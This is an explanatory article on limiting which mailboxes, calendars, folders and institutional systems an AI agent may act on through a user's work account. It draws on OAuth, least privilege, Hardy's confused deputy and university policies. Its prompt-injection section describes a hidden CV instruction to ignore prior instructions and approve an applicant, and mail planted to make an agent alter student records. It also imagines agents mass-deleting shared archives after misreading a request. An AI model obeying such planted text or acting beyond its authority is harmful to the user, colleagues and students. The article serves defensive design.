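# Deciding which mailboxes, calendars, folders and accounts an AI agent may act on for its user

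## What one account can reach, and why reach is not permission

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions in other software, such as sending mail or editing files, to carry out a task for a user. People connect agents to their work accounts to answer messages, arrange meetings and keep documents in order. But a work account usually gives its holder access to much more than their own mail, which may include a department's archive, a mailbox that several people answer, a colleague's calendar and the systems in which an institution keeps its official records. The holder has the right to give an agent access to only some of these, and the software that connects the agent seldom has information about which ones.

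An agent's *reach* is everything it can technically read or change with the credentials it holds. Its *authority* is permission to act on a resource for a given purpose, granted by someone entitled to grant it. Most of the trouble comes from assuming that an agent has authority over whatever it can reach.

### From sign-in to tool call

A language model on its own produces only text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid in which a model works with a memory and a set of tools. A tool is a function the agent uses to interact with the world outside it. Retrieval tools collect information, for instance by searching or reading a file, while execution tools change something, for instance by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. When a user asks for an update to a file, the model works out the steps, calls a file-read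 tool, generates the new content and then calls a file-write tool. Each request to a tool is a tool call, and one sentence from the user can lead to many of them.

OAuth, a widely used standard, is designed to let a mail service accept an agent's tool calls without the user giving the agent her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes it as a way for an outside application to obtain limited access to a service, either on behalf of a resource owner or on the application's own behalf. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the standard, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps with a photo-sharing service. She signs in at a server that the photo service trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own credential, called an access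 token. The printing service never sees her username or password.

An agent gets access in much the same way as the printing service. The user signs in, sees a screen listing the access the agent is requesting, and clicks to approve. The provider issues a token, and the agent's software attaches it to each call. According to the later draft of the IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a token represents a set of access attributes "such as scope and lifetime". Scope is the part of the user's access that the token gives to the application, such as reading mail but not sending it. Lifetime is how long the token works.

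An agent with such a token can therefore reach only what the user can open and the scope also allows. The scope often restricts the agent less than it seems to, because scopes tend to name kinds of operation and leave out the particular item, recipient or purpose. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls the scopes in the emerging agent standards coarse-grained and shows how a user's limits can be lost. In its example, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly as a policy, but then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. Even though every component has done its job, the mail service would accept the same credential if the agent sent the summary to Bob.

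An agent that acts on a user's behalf with the user's permissions has *delegated access*. This arrangement is common because the permissions already exist, one person can approve the connection in a minute, and the agent can immediately look for answers anywhere the user can. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* warns staff and students that agents often inherit their users' permissions, so an agent may be able to get into any Drive folder, email list or research system that the user's account can. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* warns that the same applies to files and data unless technical controls and instructions specifically limit the agent. The alternative is an *agent identity*, an account issued to the agent with its own permissions. Stanford recommends separate service accounts of this kind where feasible.

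In OAuth's photograph example, the "resource owner" is the end user who gives the approval. That is right for her own photographs but not for a department's archive. In an institution, the resource owner is the person or office that decides how a mailbox, folder or system may be used, and they may never see the consent screen. Someone who has access but doesn't make those decisions can still click to approve and produce a valid token.

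### One coordinator's account

In an invented example, a coordinator in a university department can open 120,000 items through her one work account. The figure is also made up.

| Resource | Items | Share of her reach (rounded) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Her own mailbox | 14,000 | 11.7% |
| Her own calendar | 900 | 0.8% |
| Her own cloud folder | 2,100 | 1.8% |
| A colleague's calendar | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| A shared archive | 60,000 | 50% |
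| A group repository | 3,000 | 2.5% |
| The admissions mailbox | 9,000 | 7.5% |
| Student records | 30,000 | 25% |
| **Total** | **120,000** | |

Her own mailbox, calendar and cloud folder hold 17,000 items, about 14% of the total. The other 103,000 are in places that a colleague, a team, an office or the university has some say over. Even the 14% isn't entirely hers, because she shares 240 of the 2,100 items in her cloud folder with other people, and deleting one of those can take a document away from someone else.

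Suppose she connects an agent whose tokens cover everything in the table, and types, "Clear out the old things I don't need." To her, the word "I" makes it obvious that she means her own clutter, so she would not think to spell it out. But the tokens aren't limited to her own things, and an agent that takes the request to cover everything it can open has 120,000 items to consider.

### A key to the archive room

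The same gap exists without computers. A colleague has a key to the archive room because he sometimes needs to fetch a file. He knows without being told that he may not clear the room out. The lock can't enforce that limit, because the key opens the door whatever he plans to do inside. The limit comes from an understanding between him and whoever runs the archive about what the key is for. If he lends the key to a removal firm and asks them to "make some space", the firm can enter the room but doesn't share that understanding.

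*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses an airline to illustrate this kind of distinction. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his flights. Even if the reservation agent is trustworthy, the airline might well keep that list from him so that a police request for it goes to the level of management that should decide whether to release it.

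Zhou and Zhang distinguish between the tools an AI agent can invoke and what it is authorised to do. They also note that permission for one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document does not necessarily have authority to transmit it. For example, the coordinator may read a student's record to answer that student's question, but that alone does not permit her agent to paste the record into a hosted summarising service, even though it is able to.

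### Least privilege

If reach tends to exceed authority, the obvious remedy is to reduce reach. This is the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that having fewer privileges limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone asks how a privilege was misused. Their example was the military rule of "need to know."

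Applied to the coordinator, the principle looks easy. A task that concerns her inbox needs her inbox, so the agent should get 14,000 items and no more. The difficulty lies in the word "requires". A conventional program does what its code lays down, and an engineer can list in advance the files it will open. An agent picks its route as it goes. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege must therefore begin with the choice of plan. Write *A(π)* for the permissions that a plan *π* needs and *G* for the permissions available under the current grant. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that satisfies

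*A(π) ⊆ G*,

which means that the plan needs nothing outside the grant. If no such plan turns up, the system can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or seek clarification.

If the coordinator wants a list of last year's meetings with external examiners, an agent might be able to produce it by reading her calendar, or by searching the shared archive for minutes and checking the names against student records. Anyone who looked only at the second plan would correctly find that it needs the archive and the records, and would grant access to both without learning that the list could have come from 900 calendar entries. The calendar may be incomplete, and narrow access will sometimes make the agent worse at its work, but the agent should then ask for wider access when the need appears rather than receive it beforehand.

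### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Wide access matters more because an agent usually does not have to declare, at each step, whose permission it is relying on. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines *ambient authority* as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Authority here means only the ability to get at a resource, which is reach in the sense given above. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone it is set to admit. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

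An access token doesn't fit this picture perfectly, because it is a sort of key. But if one mail token covers both the coordinator's own mailbox and the admissions mailbox, it works the same way in each. The agent never has to choose between acting as the coordinator and acting for the admissions office, so no separate step marks the switch from one to the other.

*The Confused Deputy*, which the systems designer Norm Hardy published in 1988, is the classic account of this problem. It tells a story that Hardy calls "nearly true", set in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

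1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The company also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. Staff altered the compiler so that it wrote these to a file called STAT, in the same directory.
3. To make that possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its home directory, SYSX.
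4. The company's billing information was in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
5. A customer came to know that name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
6. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had its license and agreed. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, which was lost.

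The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler could write to it for a reason unrelated to customers. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write output to another directory, but customers had good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write output to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. A special check for BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the license.

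Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the license, with no way to keep them apart. Tymshare's first fix let the compiler specify which of the two it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for a file of her own, and the compiler would write to that file without looking up a name or relying on a general license. Miller and colleagues later defined a deputy as a program that manages authorities from multiple sources, and a *confused deputy* as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately.

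The coordinator's agent has the same problem, even though all its power comes from one account, because that account combines permissions granted for different purposes. A colleague let her see his calendar, the department let her into the archive, and the university gave her access to student records. The sign-in gives the agent all of this access together, without separating it by purpose. A request to tidy up can then lead to the loss of a file in the archive, as the customer's file name led to the loss of BILL, even if nobody intends any harm.

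### Prompt injection

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone puts instructions in material that a language model will process, such as an email, a web page or a PDF, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, with no built-in division between them.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. Kim and colleagues call the attack indirect when the attacker has no contact with the agent and only leaves the text where the agent will find it. An attacker could leave such text in the coordinator's admissions mailbox, which exists to receive messages from strangers and gets them every day. If her agent can alter student records while it reads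 those messages, a stranger's instruction could lead it to change a record.

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) connects this directly to Hardy's problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which advises readers to treat the attack as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers try to detect injected text, mark data as data, and train models to prioritize genuine instructions. In the NCSC's view, all of these countermeasures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one.

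ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's explanation that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a fragment of text). The centre also says developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. That forecast could prove too pessimistic, but while it holds, an agent's reach sets the upper limit on what a successful injection can do.

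### Friction, judgement and speed

Work accounts gave people more access than they needed long before anyone connected an agent to them, and most offices managed, partly because the computer was never the only safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a code of ethics, or a lack of knowledge about computers, might protect information well enough in some settings, and they listed "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" among the outside mechanisms that could provide some of the protection. Their glossary defines a *prescript* as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is needed.

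The coordinator supplies that judgement without noticing. She knows that the archive is the department's long-term record and that the admissions mailbox has its own staff. If she opened the wrong folder, she would probably recognise it from the first few names. The permission settings include none of this knowledge because the people who set them could count on her having it. An agent may pick up some of it from instructions or context, and a capable model will often guess correctly. But Stanford warns that even well-configured agents can misunderstand a goal or choose the wrong tool.

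Doing damage by hand is also tedious. If the coordinator looked at each of the 60,000 items in the archive for five seconds before deleting it, she would need about 83 hours, or two working weeks, and a colleague would surely ask what she was doing. An agent that handled ten items a second would finish in an hour and forty minutes. Both rates are only illustrative, and people have always been able to select everything in a folder and press delete, but that is one conspicuous act in one place. UVM notes that agents can perform many actions across multiple systems in a short period, and Stanford lists bulk edits, mass emails and large data pulls among the things that make an agent's mistakes more damaging than a person's. The coordinator's agent could work through the archive, the repository and the admissions mailbox while she was in a meeting, all because it misread one sentence.

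## Sorting personal resources from shared, functional and administrative ones

To tell an agent what she knows about her account, the coordinator needs more precise categories than "mine" and "not mine". Her calendar contains meetings that other people plan to attend. The admissions mailbox isn't hers, but it may appear in her mail program as another folder under her name.

Five questions do most of the sorting:

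1. To whom did the institution assign the resource?
2. Who else relies on what is in it?
3. In whose name does an action there appear to other people?
4. Who can undo a mistake?
5. What record-keeping duties apply to the contents?

The person a folder or account is assigned to is easiest to look up and is a good first guess at whose items it holds, but the assignment describes only the container. A draft in one person's folder may be the only copy of a report that the whole department is waiting for. When the evidence conflicts, it is safer to treat the item as shared. If that is wrong, the agent has left some clutter or asked a needless question, whereas wrongly treating a shared item as personal can leave somebody without a document. But an agent that left alone every item another person had ever seen would be of little use, because several people have handled almost everything in an office.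 The agent therefore needs to know whether anyone else still needs the item, which is harder to find out than whether anyone else once received it.

### One person's mailbox, calendar and folder

A *personal digital space* is the mailbox, calendar and cloud folder assigned to one person and used for that person's own work. This is a working term, not a legal or technical standard.

A quick way to find out who a resource is assigned to is to ask what happens to it when its current user leaves. *Servicebeschreibung Service Groupware* (2021) describes the mail and calendar service at TU Darmstadt, a German technical university. Employees there automatically get a personal mailbox when they activate their university ID. Nobody has more than one, and the mailbox disappears when the university deletes the ID. A department orders a functional mailbox, such as one for a secretariat, and that mailbox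 stays until the department cancels it.

A wrong deletion in the coordinator's own mailbox mostly hurts the coordinator. If she loses a supplier's price confirmation, for example, she has to ask for it again. Often she can recover the message herself from the deleted items, and if not, the IT department may be able to restore it. *Anlagen zur Dienstvereinbarung zum Dauerbetrieb von Microsoft 365*, the annexes to a staff agreement at FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university, provide for a daily backup and for mail administrators who can restore deleted items in a user's mailbox.

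A wrong message does more harm, because it goes out in her name and the recipients may act on it before she knows it exists. The University of Rochester warns in its email policy that users can't control what recipients forward or alter after an email is sent. A wrong edit can do its damage slowly. If an agent sets up a filter that sends the external examiners' messages to a newsletter folder, the filter will keep hiding their mail until she notices.

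The university may also have a duty to keep some of the mail as records. Under Rochester's policy, a mailbox is not an appropriate place for university records, and users should move them to archival storage. An agent can clear out old mail with fairly little risk if staff have done this, but if they have left everything in the inbox, the "old things" that the coordinator wants to be rid of may include the only copy of a record.

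Changes to calendar entries have smaller effects but can affect more people. Deleting a reminder to buy train tickets inconveniences nobody but the user, but deleting time she had set aside for exam work makes her look free to colleagues who check her availability, and one of them may book the slot. Mistakenly moving a meeting by an hour affects everyone invited.

Whether a calendar counts as an official record can depend on how its owner used it. In *Consumer Federation of America v. Department of Agriculture* (2006), a consumer group sought six officials' electronic calendars to find out whether the officials had met industry representatives while the department was working on a food-safety rule. The lower court had held that the calendars were not agency records, so the group had no right to them under the Freedom of Information Act. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed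 that holding for five of the six. In its coverage before the appeal, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press described an earlier case in which a judge refused access to the calendar of a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, because it was not widely accessible and its owner had created it for his personal use. These cases concern disclosure by US federal agencies, and a university would have to look up its own rules, but they show that a calendar kept by one person is not necessarily private.

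In the cloud folder, the coordinator can overwrite or delete an unshared draft without affecting anyone else, at least while it remains a draft. For US federal agencies, *What types of documentary materials are Federal records?*, a section of the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), explains when preliminary drafts and rough notes can become records. One condition is that somebody made them available to employees other than their creator for official purposes such as approval. If the coordinator writes a room plan for herself and then sends it to the head of department for approval, the file may become a record even though it stays in the folder with her personal drafts.

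In a cloud folder, an agent can create a link that gives others access to a file, which is similar to sending them a message. The coordinator can withdraw the link later, but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Shared archives and group repositories

A *shared archive* is a store of files or messages that a unit shares and relies on as its record. Some institutions distinguish it from individual storage by what they do with each when people leave. The 2020 rules for online office software at ASH Berlin, a German university of applied sciences (*Online-Office / OpenXchange Appsuite (Nutzungsrichtlinien)*), separate data, calendars and address books labelled *Meine* ("my") from those labelled *Öffentliche* ("public"). The "my" area is for personal data that people should not normally share, and the university irrevocably deletes it when its holder leaves. The "public" area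 is for projects, committees and working groups, not the outside world, and its data are kept by passing to a system account when their owner leaves.

Deleting something from the archive by mistake can harm people who join the department later. If an agent removes the minutes of a meeting that settled how the department marks late work, nobody may miss them until a student appeals two years later. By then, the backups may not go back far enough for IT staff to restore the file, so an archive that few people open is in one way more exposed than a folder in regular use. An edit is even harder to discover than a deletion, because the file is still there and someone reading it has no reason to look for the original.

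Archives are seldom used to send messages, so the corresponding mistake would be to release a file to someone outside the unit. Old files contain the names and circumstances of people who can't object because they don't know the file has been released.

Record-keeping duties apply here to additions as well as losses. Under the eCFR, US agencies must set up access to electronic records so that it "minimizes the risk of unauthorized additions, deletions, or alterations". If an agent adds its own summary to a folder of signed minutes, a later reader may take the summary for something the committee approved.

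A *group repository* is a working store where team members put files or code for colleagues to change. It can sit on the same drive as the archive with the same permissions, and the coordinator may be free to edit both, but the group expects files in the archive to stay as they are.

People usually notice mistakes in the repository sooner. If the coordinator's agent deletes the team's timetable template, somebody will complain the same morning. Many repositories also keep earlier versions, so any member can restore the file. Repair is harder once others have used a faulty file. Suppose the agent changes the number of teaching weeks in the template from 12 to 11, and three colleagues build their timetables from it over the next fortnight. Restoring the old template takes a minute, but the three timetables remain wrong, and each colleague has to work out which of their later changes to keep.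 The version history will probably list the coordinator as the author of the change, since the agent used her account, and her colleagues will ask her for an explanation she may not have.

### Functional accounts

A *functional account* is a mailbox or login that belongs to a role or office and that several people use. *Messageries fonctionnelles*, an explainer from the Académie de La Réunion, a French regional education authority, contrasts it with a mailbox in one person's name and gives secretariats and school management as examples of functions with their own account.

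The French education ministry's *Boîtes fonctionnelles* (2026) defines three roles for who may do what in a functional mailbox. The guide's rules are for human colleagues, and it doesn't mention AI.

| Action in the functional mailbox | Owner | Member | Read-only member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages, contacts, calendar and tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send, forward, move or delete messages | Yes | Yes | No |
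| Create or change contacts and calendars | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share one item with an outsider | Yes | No | No |
| Set automatic replies and filters | Yes | No | No |
| Add members or change their roles | Yes | No | No |

Every functional mailbox must have at least one owner. In schools, the heads own all of them by default, and a head who gives up the role gets it back automatically. In administrative services, the owner is named when the mailbox is set up. Members can do nearly all of the daily work, but they can't decide who else gets access or set the automatic reply sent to every correspondent. The difference between members and owners is close to the difference between reach and authority, although an owner can still make mistakes with powers she is entitled to use.

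In the ministry's system, when one member reads a message, it appears as read to everyone. If an agent with a member's access read forty new applications overnight to prepare a summary, the admissions staff would find no unread mail in the morning and might conclude that somebody was already handling the applications. A read-only member who opens an unread message leaves it unread, so an agent with that role could prepare the same summary without causing this confusion.

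Moving items in a functional mailbox can do as much harm as deleting them. When a member moves a message to another folder within the mailbox, it moves for everyone. If a member moves contacts, calendars or tasks from the functional mailbox to a personal one, the other members can no longer see them. An agent told to gather the coordinator's scattered contacts in one place would see this as tidying, and colleagues who checked the deleted items would not find the contacts there.

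In the same system, a functional mailbox appears as a subfolder of each member's personal account, and members open it with their own login. An agent working through "all folders" could easily mistake it for another place where the user files her own mail. Members can also hide the mailbox without losing access, so a user may have forgotten one that her account can still open.

When a member starts a message from a folder in the functional mailbox, the system also selects the mailbox's identity as the sender by default. An applicant who receives a message from admissions@ will take it as the university's word, whether a person or an agent wrote it. If the agent wrongly tells her she has a place, she may turn down another offer, and a correction from the admissions staff won't get that offer back. The University of Guelph (2026) forbids its email users to give the impression that they speak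 for the university unless they have explicit authorisation, and mail from a functional address gives that impression by design.

American universities also separate functional mail from individual mail for record-keeping. *Use Microsoft 365 Responsibly*, from the records office of the University of Texas at Austin, advises student employees not to conduct a department's business from their student mailboxes. It recommends that departments give them a shared mailbox, which can have a generic name and pass from one semester's workers to the next. The supervisor owns, manages and monitors the mailbox, and the students get full access. When a student leaves, the department keeps the correspondence and the next student can read it.

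The advice also protects the students. Texas law lets members of the public request university records, and a student who answers departmental mail from her own account may expose her private messages to such a request. Separate mailboxes also protect the department's mail when a student uses an agent, because she can connect her own mailbox without giving the agent access to the department's, as long as the agent's token does not cover both.

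### Administrative systems

An *administrative system* holds an institution's official records, such as those for staff, students or finance. Its contents aren't assigned to individual users, as personal mailboxes are. A user's role lets her see or change certain fields for certain purposes, and each entry counts as the institution's statement of fact, no matter who typed it.

An edit in such a system can also change data in other systems. The annexes from FernUniversität in Hagen list the fields that a program copies from the university's local directory to its Microsoft cloud service, including a person's department, manager and whether the account is active. An error in one of these fields will therefore reach the cloud service, and a wrong account status could stop an employee from signing in there. The University of Rochester uses a person's official email address to fill in the address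 field in its learning, student and personnel systems, so one wrong address could misdirect notices from all three.

Suppose the coordinator's agent misreads a student's email about withdrawing from one course and marks her as withdrawn from the university. The change may cut off her library access and trigger a letter about fees. Registry staff can change the field back, but other people will have to deal with the consequences, and the student may have spent a weekend believing she had lost her place. A wrong deletion could remove the evidence that she ever passed an exam. The system's log would show the coordinator's login, and the letter would carry the university's name.

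Institutions already divide administrative power among people. Hagen assigns separate roles for resetting passwords, managing licences, administering mailboxes and reading usage reports. One role can view but not change the administrators' settings, and the annexes advise having only two to four "global administrators", who have access to most functions and data. These arrangements date from when the concern was careless or overburdened human administrators, but they are equally useful for deciding what an agent should be able to do.

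### Privately owned, or only assigned

The word "personal" is ambiguous because it can mean that someone owns a resource or that it is assigned to them for their own use. The coordinator owns the phone she bought and the email account she pays for. Her work mailbox is personal in the second sense, since the university assigned it to her and nobody else normally uses it. The term for this in Hagen's annexes is *persönlicher dienstlicher Account*, a personal official account. Its storage is exclusively for the user, and superiors generally have no access, but the university forbids private use.

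Many employers own the accounts they assign to employees. The University of Rochester states that it owns all university email accounts and, subject to copyright and other intellectual property rights, the data in them. It allows some private use, as long as this doesn't interfere with work or the network. So an employer can own a mailbox that is assigned to one employee and contains her personal messages.

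US federal rules distinguish personal files from official records by how they are used. The eCFR defines personal files as material belonging to an individual that is "not used to conduct agency business", and excludes them from the government's property. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires staff to mark such files clearly and keep them apart from official records. An earlier version of the Code added that a label such as "personal" was not enough to determine a document's status, and that any document an official had used for public business was a federal record.

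European privacy law limits what an employer may do with its own property. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a European Court of Human Rights case, an employee had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's instruction to answer customers. The company banned all private use of its equipment, but he used the account to write to his fiancée and his brother. The company recorded the messages and dismissed him. A smaller panel of the court found no violation of his rights in 2016, but the Grand Chamber disagreed in 2017, holding that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero."

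The judgment did not forbid employers to monitor. According to the Council of Europe's *ECHR* (2017), the Romanian courts wrongly failed to determine whether the man had received notice that the company might monitor him. They also failed to consider the extent of the monitoring, the company's specific reasons for it, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Libert v. France* (2018) describes a more detailed rule that French courts have developed about files. Since 2001, an employer may not read an employee's personal messages on a work computer, even if it has banned private use. Since a 2005 ruling, the employer may open files the employee has identified as personal only in her presence or after calling her, unless there is a serious risk or other exceptional circumstance. In 2006, the French Court of Cassation added that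 everything else on the computer counts as professional by default, so the employer may open it in her absence. CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives employers the same default.

Mr Libert, a railway employee, labelled a whole drive on his work computer "personal data". The drive was normally called "data", and staff used it for work documents. His employer opened files on it while he was away and dismissed him over what it found. The French courts held that the label could not make everything on the drive private, and the European court found no violation. Someone who marked her entire work account as personal would be making much the same mistake.

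Ownership of the device matters too. CGT Santé's *Preuve déloyale et vie privée* (2025), a French union's legal newsletter, reports a case about an employee's own USB sticks. French law presumes that a stick is professional if it has been connected to the work computer and its files are not marked personal. In the Cour de cassation's *Soc., 25 sept. 2024, n° 23-13.992* (2024), the employee argued that her employer had never shown that the sticks were connected when it took them. The court held that opening files on unconnected personal sticks in her absence invaded her privacy, but it still admitted the evidence.

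These cases all concern what an employer may read. They don't give the employee a right to delete the department's correspondence or let an outside service process it. The coordinator can have a strong claim to privacy in her sister's email without having any right to decide what happens to the examiners' reports stored next to it.

### Resources that fit more than one description

Messages from other people are the most common mixed case. A student writes to the coordinator that he missed an exam because he was ill. The message is in her mailbox, and she may file it, but the facts are about him, and the university may need the message to decide whether he can retake the exam. The sender still has rights after delivery, as Rochester's reservation for copyright implies. Data protection law adds another claim. *Courriels professionnels*, a comment by the law firm CMS, discusses a French ruling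 that emails an employee sends or receives through a work account are that employee's personal data. CMS considers this excessive because it confuses the document with the personal information in it. On either view, the student keeps an interest in what the message reveals about his health.

Letters can also mix private and official matters. Under the US rule that FindLaw reproduces, a document that a federal agency receives is a federal record if it contains both. An agent shouldn't treat a message as disposable just because it opens with holiday news. It makes sense for the coordinator's agent to distinguish between labeling, forwarding and deleting the student's letter. A label affects only how she finds the letter, while forwarding it discloses his illness, and deleting it may remove something a decision depends on.

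A meeting invitation sent from the coordinator's own calendar also reaches other people's calendars. At TU Darmstadt, users can send one another meeting requests and assign one another tasks. Rooms also have calendars, and a department can set a room to accept any booking automatically if it is free. Other rooms pass conflicts, or all bookings, to a person who decides. If the coordinator's agent moves a weekly seminar to look for a better time, it may release a room that someone else's request takes within seconds. Moving the seminar back in her calendar won't recover the room. The same service refuses an entire series of bookings if one date conflicts with another booking, so a small error can also leave her with no room for the term. An entry with no guests and no room is in effect personal until the agent adds either.

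Files that the coordinator owns and others edit are harder to recognise because they look like the rest of her folder. Hagen's meeting software, for example, stores each recording in the organiser's personal storage, but every participant can open it. If the organiser's agent clears out large video files, the participants lose the recording too. Under ASH Berlin's rules, the role of creator or owner decides what happens to a file when someone leaves, and users can look up that role in the file's menu. An agent can learn from that role who can delete the file, but not who would miss it. A list of the people with access is better evidence, but imperfect, since a colleague may have stopped needing a document years ago. Until somebody has checked, the coordinator's agent should treat all 240 shared items in her folder as shared resources.

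Sharing also works in the other direction, when someone else owns a file and shares it with the coordinator. The Ministère de l'Éducation nationale distinguishes *délégation*, which opens everything in a functional mailbox, from *partage*, which opens one item. A colleague who shares a budget spreadsheet with the coordinator gives her access to that spreadsheet only, even if it appears in a list beside her own files. Depending on the software, "remove" may only take it off her list, or it may delete it for everybody. An agent can also ruin the spreadsheet by clearing its cells, and a rule that forbids deleting other people's files but permits any edit would not prevent this.

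Delegation can extend to a whole calendar or mailbox. At TU Darmstadt, users may give another person access to their mailbox and permission to send mail on their behalf. The coordinator's colleague let her see his calendar so that she could find times for meetings, but it remains his personal calendar. Its entries may include a medical appointment or an interview for another job, and an agent that copied them into a summary of "everyone's week" would reveal things he had shown to one person for one purpose. His original consent may not settle whether she may pass his permission on to an agent at all.

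### The coordinator's account, sorted

After this sorting, 16,760 of the 120,000 items, still about 14%, are in her personal digital space and outside the shared part of her cloud folder. That is an upper estimate of what she can treat as her own, because it includes students' letters and meetings with other people. The number of items is also a poor measure of the harm they can do. Her own calendar holds less than 1% of the items she can reach, yet one wrong change to a meeting can disrupt a dozen people's afternoon. The entries below are for her invented university, and another institution may keep different records or have other ways to repair mistakes.

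| Resource and items | Kind | Assigned to | Who else relies on it | Name others see | Who can undo a mistake | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own mailbox (14,000) | Personal, with other people's letters | Coordinator | Some correspondents | Hers | She or IT, except for sent mail | Some messages |
| Her own calendar (900) | Personal, except for meetings with others | Coordinator | People she meets | Hers | She, with the guests' help | Possibly some entries |
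| Unshared files in her cloud folder (1,860) | Personal | Coordinator | Usually nobody | Hers | She or IT | Some finished documents |
| Shared files in her cloud folder (240) | Mixed | Coordinator | Co-editors and readers | Hers | She or IT, with the co-editors | Some documents |
| A colleague's calendar (1,000) | Another person's personal resource | Colleague | Colleague and people he meets | His, or hers on his behalf | Colleague | Possibly some entries |
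| Shared archive (60,000) | Shared | Department | Present and future staff | The department's | IT, if someone notices in time | Yes |
| Group repository (3,000) | Shared | Project team | Team members | Hers, in the version history | Team members | Some final versions |
| Admissions mailbox (9,000) | Functional | Admissions office | Staff and applicants | The office's | Mailbox owner or IT, except for sent mail | Yes |
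| Student records (30,000) | Administrative | University | Students and several offices | The university's | Registry staff | Yes |

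## Establishing who may authorise the agent

The coordinator can open the admissions mailbox because her role includes helping with applications. If she wants to connect an agent to it, two people's consent may matter. The *user's consent* is her agreement that the agent may act with her login. The *resource owner's consent* comes from whoever decides how the mailbox may be used, here the head of admissions. The sign-in screen usually collects only the coordinator's consent.

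*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) illustrates the difference. Facebook's users had let a company called Power Ventures into their accounts, and a US appeals court held that their permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company in writing to stay out. The court compared this to borrowing the key to a friend's safe-deposit box. You have her permission to open the box, but you also need the bank's permission to enter the building, and the bank may turn you away if you arrive carrying a shotgun.

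Most people who connect an agent to a work account assume that a right to use something includes a right to have software use it for them. Two papers from 2026 defend versions of that assumption.

### The case for delegation

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an AI agent, with a strong presumption against blocking the agent. The paper is mainly about shops, social networks and publishers, many of which treat every automated visitor as a malicious bot.

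They start from the idea that an agent is only a means for the user to exercise an entitlement she already has, not one of its own. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them herself. If a hospital refuses to deal with the surrogate, it blocks the patient's own authority.

Services often forbid customers to share an account with another person, but Pattison and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify forbidding AI agents. A friend who borrows a subscription, they say, gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, while an agent gains nothing for itself and was never going to become a customer. They think an agent is closer to a web browser, and that a service shouldn't make access depend on which browser someone uses.

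The agent has to stay within the scope and purposes that the user sets, and within any limits that apply to the user herself. If it also collected training data for its developer while shopping for her, it would be acting outside the delegation. It should identify itself to the service as an authorised agent. The service may restrict it to deal with a concrete risk, provided that the restriction passes three tests:

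1. It is well suited to reducing the risk.
2. No milder restriction would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

Server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties can justify a restriction, but a wish to keep customers locked in or speculation about what might go wrong cannot. According to the paper, for example, Wikipedia acted properly in March 2026 when it banned TomWikiAssist, an agent that had been editing and writing articles.

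Pattison and colleagues also think that the same principles apply to other kinds of digital access, such as data that a business keeps with a software company. That is closer to the coordinator's situation, but the argument is harder to sustain there. A shopper uses her own account for her own purposes, whereas the coordinator has access to the admissions mailbox so that she can do the university's work, and the university could withdraw that access at any time. The reply about account sharing doesn't apply well either, because universities forbid staff to lend out their logins in order to control who reads applicants' letters, not to prevent lost sales. An agent that gains nothing from the letters may still send their contents to a company with which the university has no contract.

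### A "delegation right" and who should control it

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define the right more narrowly. A *delegation right* is an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges that she already has, subject to four qualifiers:

- **Revocable:** she can end the proxy's access at any time.
- **Identity-preserving:** the proxy represents her and does not become a new account holder.
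- **Scope-limited:** it may do only what both her own privileges and her instructions allow.
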